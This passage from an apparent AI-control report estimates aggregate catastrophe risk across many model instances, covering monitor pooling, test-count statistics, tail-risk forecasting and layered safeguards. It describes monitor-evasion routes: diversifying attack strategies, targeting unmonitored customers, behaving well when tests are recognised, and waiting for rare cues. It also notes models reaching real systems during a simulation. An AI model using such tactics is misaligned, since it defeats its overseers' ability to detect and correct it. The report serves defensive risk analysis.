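A suspicious total doesn't show which instances made the attempts. If 3,000 instances have each made an attempt that raised their score by 1, about 1,050 instances score above 3.1, and only 55 of those have made an attempt. That is 5%, compared with 0.3% in a random sample, so the scores help inspectors decide where to look, but most of the high-scoring instances are harmless. Operators can stop all the instances without knowing which ones made attempts, because the total is evidence about the shared policy. To undo the harm, however, they have to find the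 work that caused it.

Totals for smaller groups can narrow the search. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) treats the search for one guilty sender among many as a form of pooling. Operators could similarly divide a million instances into 100 groups of 10,000 by customer or by codebase. If all 3,000 attempts were in one group, its total would rise by 30 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for each group if the attempts were spread evenly.

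Diversification weakens the evidence further, because different strategies may leave different traces. Suppose a monitor keeps 100 independent scores for each instance, and each of 100 strategies raises a different score by 1. If 3,000 attempts use the same strategy, the total for one score rises by three standard deviations. If the attempts are spread evenly over the strategies, each total rises by 0.03 standard deviations, and the sum of all 100 totals rises by 0.3 of its own standard deviation. With *m* strategies, the signal in the sum is √*m* times weaker than the signal from a single shared strategy. Copies tend to make the same choices, which helps operators who pool evidence, as long as the monitor measures the trace those choices leave.

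Privacy limits how much evidence operators can pool. For general research, Clio leaves out business customers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private information can still leak from its summaries. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, but it still excludes some trusted organisations whose contracts forbid keeping their data. An untrusted model that could recognise those customers might make its attempts only when working for them.

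Adding up scores requires sharing much less private information than grouping similar conversations does. Suppose ten companies each run 100,000 instances of one model, and 300 instances at each company make an attempt that raises their monitor score by 1. Each company's total rises by about 0.95 standard deviations, which looks like chance, but the combined total rises by three standard deviations. The companies could detect this combined rise by sharing one number each, provided they all used the same monitor and knew their own baselines. Someone would still have to compare the transcripts to find out what the attempts had in common.

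## How can anyone show that the risk per instance is small enough?

Monitoring and inspection produce evidence about instances that are already running, but operators need reason to believe that each instance is very unlikely to cause harm before they start a million of them. If the instances are independent and the total risk must stay below 1%, the probability *p* that any one instance causes harm can be no more than about 1 in 100 million.

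### How many clean tests would be enough?

The simplest evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. If the true risk per test is *p*, all *N* independent tests are clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−*Np*</sup> when *p* is small. Testers who see no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The limit is the value for which

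e<sup>−*Np*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

This is the *rule of three*. It means that a model with a risk above the limit would pass the tests less than 5% of the time, not that *p* has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on *p* | Aggregate risk at that limit, a million independent instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | over 99.99% |
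| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 95% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 26% |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 3% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Operators therefore need 300 million tests without a failure, and the model's *p* has to be well below 1 in 100 million for it to have a good chance of passing them all. A model with a *p* of exactly 1 in 100 million would fail at least once 95% of the time, while one with a *p* of 1 in a billion would pass every test 74% of the time. If one test fails, the upper limit on *p* rises to about 4.7/*N*, so operators would need about 470 million tests with only that one failure.

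To limit the aggregate risk across *n* instances to a small value *R*, testers need about 3*n*/*R* tests with no failures. For a limit of 1%, that is 300 tests for every instance in use. If each test takes as much computing power as a real task, testing takes 300 times as much computing power as the real tasks.

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts shows that developers can collect records on this scale, although most of those runs gave the model too little opportunity to cause harm to count as tests. Reviewers also have to notice the failures, and if they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*N*.

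### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight-control system that is allowed at most a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before it failed. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

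The two NASA researchers allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run many copies at once. Ten million instances would accumulate 10 billion hours in about six weeks. But a developer with enough computing power to test that many instances can also put that many into use, which lowers the acceptable risk per instance.

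Fixing the failures found in testing helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In a military-style command and control system described in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

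In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and proving a more ambitious claim would require much more driving.

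| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

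Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven almost the distance in the first row, but mostly while carrying passengers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%, which implies that Waymo's cars still had about 185 such crashes.

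Frequent failures take far less driving to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, those rates give about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be chance. Society can learn from driverless cars' crashes because it can survive each one. An AI operator can learn from minor misbehaviour in the same way, but can't use this method for a harm that must never happen even once.

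### Confidence from sources other than tests

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. For an observer who knows nothing in advance, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours without failure, after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without one, is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

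A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more. If each instance counts as one unit of time, a 99% chance that the next million instances cause no harm requires 99 million tests without harm. That is a third of the number the rule of three requires, but still far more than the number of instances in use.

A gradual release doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an operator starts with 1,000 clean instances and adds more in small steps, as long as nothing goes wrong, until a million have run. By the same formula, the chance of reaching a million without any harm is 0.1% for an observer with no other knowledge. A gradual release limits how much damage occurs before the operator notices, but it does little to prevent the first harm.

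Observers with good reasons for confidence can start from a stronger belief, but the tests then add very little to it. In one version of the model, the observer's median estimate of the time to failure rises by the number of hours tested without failure. To claim a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

A developer's past successes are also weaker evidence than they may seem. If *n* earlier products all met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one does is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models in a row, the chance that the sixth is unsafe would still be 1 in 7. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

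### Forecasting rare behaviour from the most dangerous queries

A test that only records whether a model caused harm discards useful information, because a model that refused a request might still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast those in a much larger set.

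They begin with queries drawn at random from the same source as those expected in real use. For each one, they either collect many responses and count how often the behaviour occurs, or calculate the exact probability of one particular response from the model's token probabilities. The second method is much cheaper but misses other responses with the same meaning. They then convert each elicitation probability *p*<sub>i</sub> into a score,

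ψ<sub>i</sub> = −ln(−ln *p*<sub>i</sub>),

which rises as *p*<sub>i</sub> rises.

The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one named after the mathematician Gumbel. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

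ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is the value of ψ at which *S*(ψ) equals 1/*n*, or −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability's exponent goes from −6 to −4 when the queries are ten times rarer, so each further tenfold step multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

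| Share of queries | Elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Finally, Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk if the model answers each query once. They use the earlier formula for independent attempts, with a separate *p*<sub>i</sub> for each query. They draw the *p*<sub>i</sub> at random, using measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries rarer than any in the test. In the example above, 100,000 queries have an aggregate risk of about 12%, even though the most dangerous of them typically has only about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the behaviour.

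### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts were that close in 72% of cases.

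The Gumbel method's estimates of this highest probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the probability 72% of the time, and the Gumbel method 34% of the time. Forecasts of aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. If the forecast is 1%, the true risk could easily be 20%, so the method is better for warning of danger than for certifying that a model meets a strict limit.

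A second set of experiments is closer to the problem of untrusted instances. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

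The line depends on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can shift it considerably. The choice of the Gumbel pattern rests on an analogy with how models improve during training and on a good fit to the data, not on a proof. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their tests, though they expect the method to work for billions of queries. If the sample missed a rare kind of query with a much higher risk, the forecast would be too low, and the ten scores would not reveal the error.

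### Making rare outputs common

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by collecting responses takes a very large number of them. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 500 responses will include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by using *importance sampling*, a standard method for studying rare events.

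They make an altered version of the model that misbehaves much more often, collect responses from it, and correct for the alteration. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives response *x*, *Q*(*x*) the probability that the altered one does, and *h*(*x*) be 1 if a judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from *k* responses is the average of

*h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

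Suppose an altered model gives harmful responses half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those responses. In a sample of 500 responses from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Averaged over all 500, this gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 for the original. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

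Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Its estimates largely agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent questions. Some of its estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to check those.

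Even a precise risk estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of similar queries, because ordinary rewordings sometimes changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to forecast the most dangerous cases among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and the random split could put versions of the same request in both.

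Importance sampling can fail without warning if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original. For example, an alteration that makes a model comply with harmful requests may not make it more likely to sabotage its operators. If the altered model hardly ever produces the relevant behaviour, most samples will contain none of it and the estimate will be far too low. Angell and colleagues also point out that their method requires access to the model's weights, and that the judge might miss harm caused by a capable misaligned model. They tested single responses from models that don't reason step by step, not agents on long tasks.

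### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Both methods need some sign of the harmful behaviour in a sample. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues for estimating the probability of catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without finding any input that causes one. Its hypothetical example is an AI engineering assistant with a separate detector that flags catastrophic plans. The goal is to calculate how often the detector would flag a plan over a whole range of inputs.

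A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In ARC's simplest method, the analyst describes the possible inputs with a bell curve in many dimensions, which has an average for each number and a measure of how the numbers vary together. The analyst then works out the same quantities after the first layer, approximates the result with a new bell curve, and repeats this for every layer. The last curve gives the probability that the detector responds.

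Such a calculation can produce probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose the detector responds only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a response is 0.01<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. But if one plan activates all 20, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Finding the dependencies that matter is difficult, and a method that describes typical behaviour well may leave out a feature that matters only in catastrophes. ARC considers this a major open question.

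When ARC published its case in 2024, its methods had not done better than importance sampling. Later that year, Wu and Hilton worked on a simpler version of the problem, estimating the probability that a model produces one particular token in response to artificial prompts. Angell and colleagues also relied on sampling for the savings they achieved in 2026. Estimating risk from a model's internal structure is therefore still a research goal, and operators can't yet use it to show that *p* is below 1 in 100 million.

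### When tests don't resemble deployment

All these calculations assume that the tested inputs represent those in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure from one environment does not carry over to another. Jones and colleagues studied differences in the number of queries but not in the kind of query. Even ARC's method needs a description of the inputs.

A small mismatch between the tests and real tasks can make the limit on *p* far too low. Suppose one real task in 1,000 has a feature that never appears in the tests, and the model always causes harm on those tasks. The model could pass 300 million tests, which would put the limit on *p* at 1 in 100 million, when the true figure was 1 in 1,000.

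An untrusted model could create such a mismatch by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, harm occurs in tests only 1 − *r* times as often as in real use, so the limit rises to

3/[*N*(1 − *r*)].

A model that recognises 90% of tests would have to pass 3 billion of them instead of 300 million, and one that recognises 99% would have to pass 30 billion. If it recognises every test, no number of passes is enough. Testers don't know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, and they can't measure it reliably if the model has a reason to hide what it notices.

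Better sampling doesn't remove this problem. If the model behaves well because a query looks like a test, its elicitation probability for that query really is low, and measuring it more precisely will only confirm that. The ten highest scores in a set of recognisable tests provide no information about queries the model takes to be real.

Current models can often tell when someone is testing them. In experiments, models have distinguished test transcripts from real ones well above chance, and advanced models from several developers have written in their reasoning that a task was probably a test. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Recognising a test also doesn't show that a model would behave worse in real use.

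Models also make mistakes about whether a situation is a test. In the four cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained access to real systems. ARC argues that even a very careful deceptive model would occasionally make the opposite mistake and take a test for a real opportunity. Since it would then cause harm deliberately, it should have a higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless model. A sufficiently good estimate of tail risk could reveal this difference even if the model never tried to cause harm in any test that was actually run.

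Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using records of real tasks, and Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously during deployment. Both bring the evidence closer to real use, but a model may also wait for a rare cue. If the cue appears at random in one task in 10 million, 300 million representative tests will include it about 30 times, while a forecast based on 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it. If the cue is a future public event, it can't appear in records of past tasks, and every instance could have a clean record until the event happens.

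## How should a limit on total risk be divided among instances and safeguards?

Clean tests can't yet show that the risk per instance is as low as 1 in 100 million. Aircraft designers have long worked to an even stricter limit that they can't test directly either. They start from an accident rate that society will tolerate and divide it among the failures that could cause an accident.

### How aviation arrives at one in a billion

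The European guidance on aircraft systems, known as AMC 25.1309, sets out the calculation for large aircraft in four steps.

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New aircraft should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours.
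4. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic. Each gets a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of pitch control, whatever combination of faults produces it. The regulators admit that 100 is an arbitrary number, but using it lets the designers of one system check their work before anyone has analysed the rest. If each of 100 conditions has a one in a billion chance of occurring, the union bound puts the chance of at least one occurring at no more than one in 10 million, even if the conditions are related.

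Designers usually meet the limit by duplicating parts. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Since the parts may not fail independently, designers also have to look for shared causes of failure and ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can lead to a catastrophe. In 1989, for example, fragments of a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 over Iowa and left the pilots with almost no control.

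Aviation regulators require a stricter development process for software whose errors would have worse consequences, rather than assigning the software a failure probability. An AI model is more like software than like a pump in this respect, because every copy has the same flaws. Operators who adopt aviation's figures therefore can't use aviation's method of meeting them.

Aviation's limit is also a rate, so it allows more accidents as traffic grows. One accident per 10 million flight hours means five accidents a year at 50 million hours a year, and ten at 100 million. For a harm that must not happen even once, operators need to limit the total risk, so each instance's share has to shrink as the number of instances grows.

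### A risk budget for a group of instances

Suppose an operator will accept at most a 1% chance per year of a particular catastrophe. Its instances carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in a hundred gives an instance enough access to cause the catastrophe. The operator's analysts have found five ways this could happen.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tolerable chance of the catastrophe in a year | 1% |
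| Reserve for routes that nobody has thought of | 0.5% |
| Allowance for each of the five known routes | 0.1% |
| Tasks with dangerous access in a year | 3.65 million |
| Limit for each route on each such task | 1 in 3.65 billion |

The reserve is as arbitrary as aviation's 100 conditions, but without it the budget would be valid only if the analysts had found every route. If the operator can't rule out that every instance will make an attempt, the safeguards have to provide the whole reduction to 1 in 3.65 billion.

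Dividing the budget by the number of tasks makes sense only for risks that arise separately on each task. Doubt about a fact that all the instances share, as in the 5% example, stays the same however many tasks there are. If there is a 2% chance that the monitors have a blind spot that some instance is sure to exploit, the total risk is at least 2%, and the operator has exceeded the budget however safe the instances are in other respects. The budget therefore needs a separate entry for shared faults, which the operator counts once for each model and set of safeguards.

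### A safety case with numbers

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides a total in this way for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The researchers set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products.

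| Source of harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions. The researchers leave malice and mistakes to other safety cases. They split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the agent's actions in the company's own systems, but don't say how to divide the limit of 1 in 40,000 between them. Their draft sets a limit of 1 in 40,000 for the code route alone, which would leave nothing for the other. They acknowledge that they haven't derived the overall figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. The draft is meant to support a decision about funding further work, not about deploying the agent, and the company hasn't yet gathered most of the evidence.

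The researchers assign every harm to exactly one branch so that the limits add up. An upper limit only requires every harm to fall into at least one branch, because counting a harm twice overstates the total, which errs on the side of caution. Leaving a harm out of every branch is the more serious error, because the total could then be too low.

In this safety case, "instance" means a deployed configuration, made up of a model version, the software around it and its permissions. The limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore applies to the total risk from all of RobotCorp's running copies, but the researchers don't count the copies or their tasks. If the copies did 1,000 tasks a day for 90 days, the allowance for scheming would be 1 in 3.6 billion per task. Doubling the number of tasks would halve that allowance.

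A limit on one company's risk also doesn't limit the total risk from all companies. If 1,000 companies each met RobotCorp's limit, the chance of unacceptable harm at one or more of them could be as high as 10% every three months. Nagaraj and Lee find that companies whose systems can spread harm to one another invest too little in prevention when each decides for itself. This is an argument for having a regulator set the limit on total risk.

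### How Anthropic and METR rate the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a real company's models but describes the risk in words. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears across most situations. It also considers catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment likely to be mitigated. It rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" mainly because of the July incident at AISI, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

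One of these arguments depends on the number of attempts. For reversible harms, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably act many times, often where monitors could see it. Monitors would then probably catch at least one of these actions, and staff could limit the damage.

How many attempts this takes depends on how much of the work the monitors check. The blog lists a checking rate of 25% for potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% for much of the other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the checks are random and monitors recognise every attempt they see, a 90% chance of catching at least one attempt takes eight attempts at the 25% rate and about 1,150 at the 0.2% rate. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of those 1,150 would almost certainly succeed. The blog adds that the cyber incidents behind the higher rating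 all happened in traffic checked at 0.2%.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic was entitled to redact the review but did not.

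Neither Anthropic nor METR gives a risk figure that operators could scale up with the number of instances. METR is confident mainly because it thinks no instance is capable enough to succeed, and if that is true, running more instances doesn't add risk. But it could stop being true of every instance at once when a more capable model replaces the current one.

### Do layered safeguards multiply?

A limit of 1 in 3.65 billion looks more achievable if several safeguards must all fail before an attempt causes harm. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer each check every attempt, and each misses 1% of them. If their misses are independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both.

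But some attempts may be hard for both to recognise. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards at once through one shared weakness. Nuclear engineers often estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that defeats them all. If two safeguards each miss a share *q* of attempts, the share that both miss is about

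β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]².

If *q* is 1% and a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the chance that both safeguards miss an attempt is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 1 in 925. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past both safeguards is 66%, compared with 9.5% if the safeguards missed independently of each other.

| Safeguards | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of misses have a common cause | At least one of 1,000 attempts gets through, with the common cause |
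|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 66% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 | 63% |

A third safeguard adds almost no protection, because the common cause defeats it too. Reducing the share of misses due to the common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, since two safeguards would then both miss only about 1 attempt in 5,000. These figures assume that the common cause affects attempts at random, rather than making the safeguards consistently miss one strategy.

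Several safeguards can fail together from one mundane cause. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a single setting switched off two protections for Anthropic's outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026: the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests and the log of what those classifiers flagged. About 133 million exchanges took place without either. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but the failure had also removed the record that could have revealed it sooner.

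RobotCorp's safety case depends on the same kind of independence. Every code change must pass a review that combines different tools with an analysis that looks for harm spread over several changes. The researchers class the assumption that these measures share no weakness as an unresolved problem of high severity. For example, if the coding agent helps write the tools that check its code, those tools may have the same blind spots, and several of them may catch no more than one would. The researchers therefore count only tools that the agent did not help make, and propose measuring whether the tools miss the same faults.

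### Do separate developers make separate mistakes?

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time.

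If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

Writing separate programs still helped a great deal. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average pair failed together on only about 13. If the failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. The experiment used students and a single problem, so its exact figures don't apply to other software, but it shows that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying failure rates.

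Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

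*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. These findings are a reason to doubt that a second model makes an independent monitor. But the studies don't give a value for β, because models that choose the same wrong answer in a quiz won't necessarily miss the same attempt. Operators could estimate β by showing both monitors the same planted attempts and counting how many both miss.

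### Agreement between several models

Different models can also check one another before an output reaches anyone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers a group of models in which some are safe, but nobody knows which ones. It treats an output as trustworthy only if several of the models could plausibly have produced it.

Suppose there are *k* models, and the operator assumes that at least *s* of them are safe. The software picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates the probability that each of the *k* models would give this output, and accepts it with probability

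(average of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

If it rejects the output, it tries again with a new draw. After *R* rejections it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

For example, suppose two of three models are safe. If each of the three has a 2% chance of producing a certain harmless program, the ratio is 1 and the software always accepts that program. If the unsafe model has a 3% chance of producing a program with a hidden flaw, and each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance, the software accepts the flawed program only about once in every 10,000 times it is drawn.

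Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In a single round, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular output equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it. This is at most the average probability that the *s* safest models give it, and *R* rounds multiply the chance by at most *R*. The proof works for any set of unsafe outputs, so it is useful for flaws that no inspection could find, because nobody has to define the unsafe outputs in advance or be able to recognise them.

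The method's main drawback is that it sometimes gives no answer. Let *Z* be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output. *Z* is 1 if the models are identical and close to 0 if they have almost no outputs in common. The chance that the method gives no answer is (1 − *Z*)<sup>*R*</sup>.

| Rounds allowed, *R* | Limit on risk, relative to the safest models | Abstains if *Z* is 10% | Abstains if *Z* is 1% | Abstains if *Z* is 0.1% |
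|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 100 times | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | almost never | 0.004% | 37% |

More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the guarantee and require more computing, since all the models must evaluate every draw. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Two models can write equally good programs that differ in almost every line.

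The guarantee covers one request at a time, so the limit on total risk grows with the number of requests. If the safe models have an average risk of 1 in a trillion and *R* is 100, the total risk over a million requests is at most 1 in 10,000. The limit on secret messages hidden in the outputs grows in the same way. Each output can leak at most log<sub>2</sub>(*R* + 1) bits, or 6.7 bits if *R* is 100, so a million outputs could leak up to 6.7 million bits.

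Copies of a single model can't check each other this way. Each copy assigns the same probability to a given output as the others do, so the software always accepts the first output. The method also offers little protection against requests that mislead most models at once.

### What it costs to lower the total

Operators can reduce the number of instances with dangerous access. Going from 10,000 to 100 lowers the union bound a hundredfold, although the true risk may fall much less if all the instances share a flaw that a hundred are enough to expose. Removing the access from every instance avoids this problem. Nagaraj and Lee argue that it also protects against later, more capable models, whereas detection has to improve as the models do. They also prove that monitoring can't change the chance of an irreversible harm, but their proof assumes that no review can intercept the action that causes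 it.

Restricting access means people have to do the work themselves or go without it. Anthropic accepted some of this loss with Mythos 5, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes as available only by invitation because of its cyber abilities. Other customers got Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards. The blog's author thinks that equally capable models from other developers were already freely available. If so, the restriction lowered the risk from Anthropic's instances more than the risk to society.

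Limiting the harm from each success can mean that unacceptable harm takes many successes instead of one. If unacceptable harm means a loss of $10 million and no instance can spend more than $10,000, at least 1,000 instances have to succeed. Ten thousand independent attempts with a 1% success rate would produce about 100 successes, and the chance of reaching 1,000 would be negligible. But a flaw that let every attempt succeed would still cause ten times the unacceptable loss. RobotCorp's safety case includes a physical version of this safeguard, with hardware that limits what the robots can do regardless of their code. Such limits also restrict legitimate work, such as large payments or heavy lifting. They don't help against harms like the theft of a secret, where one success does all the damage.

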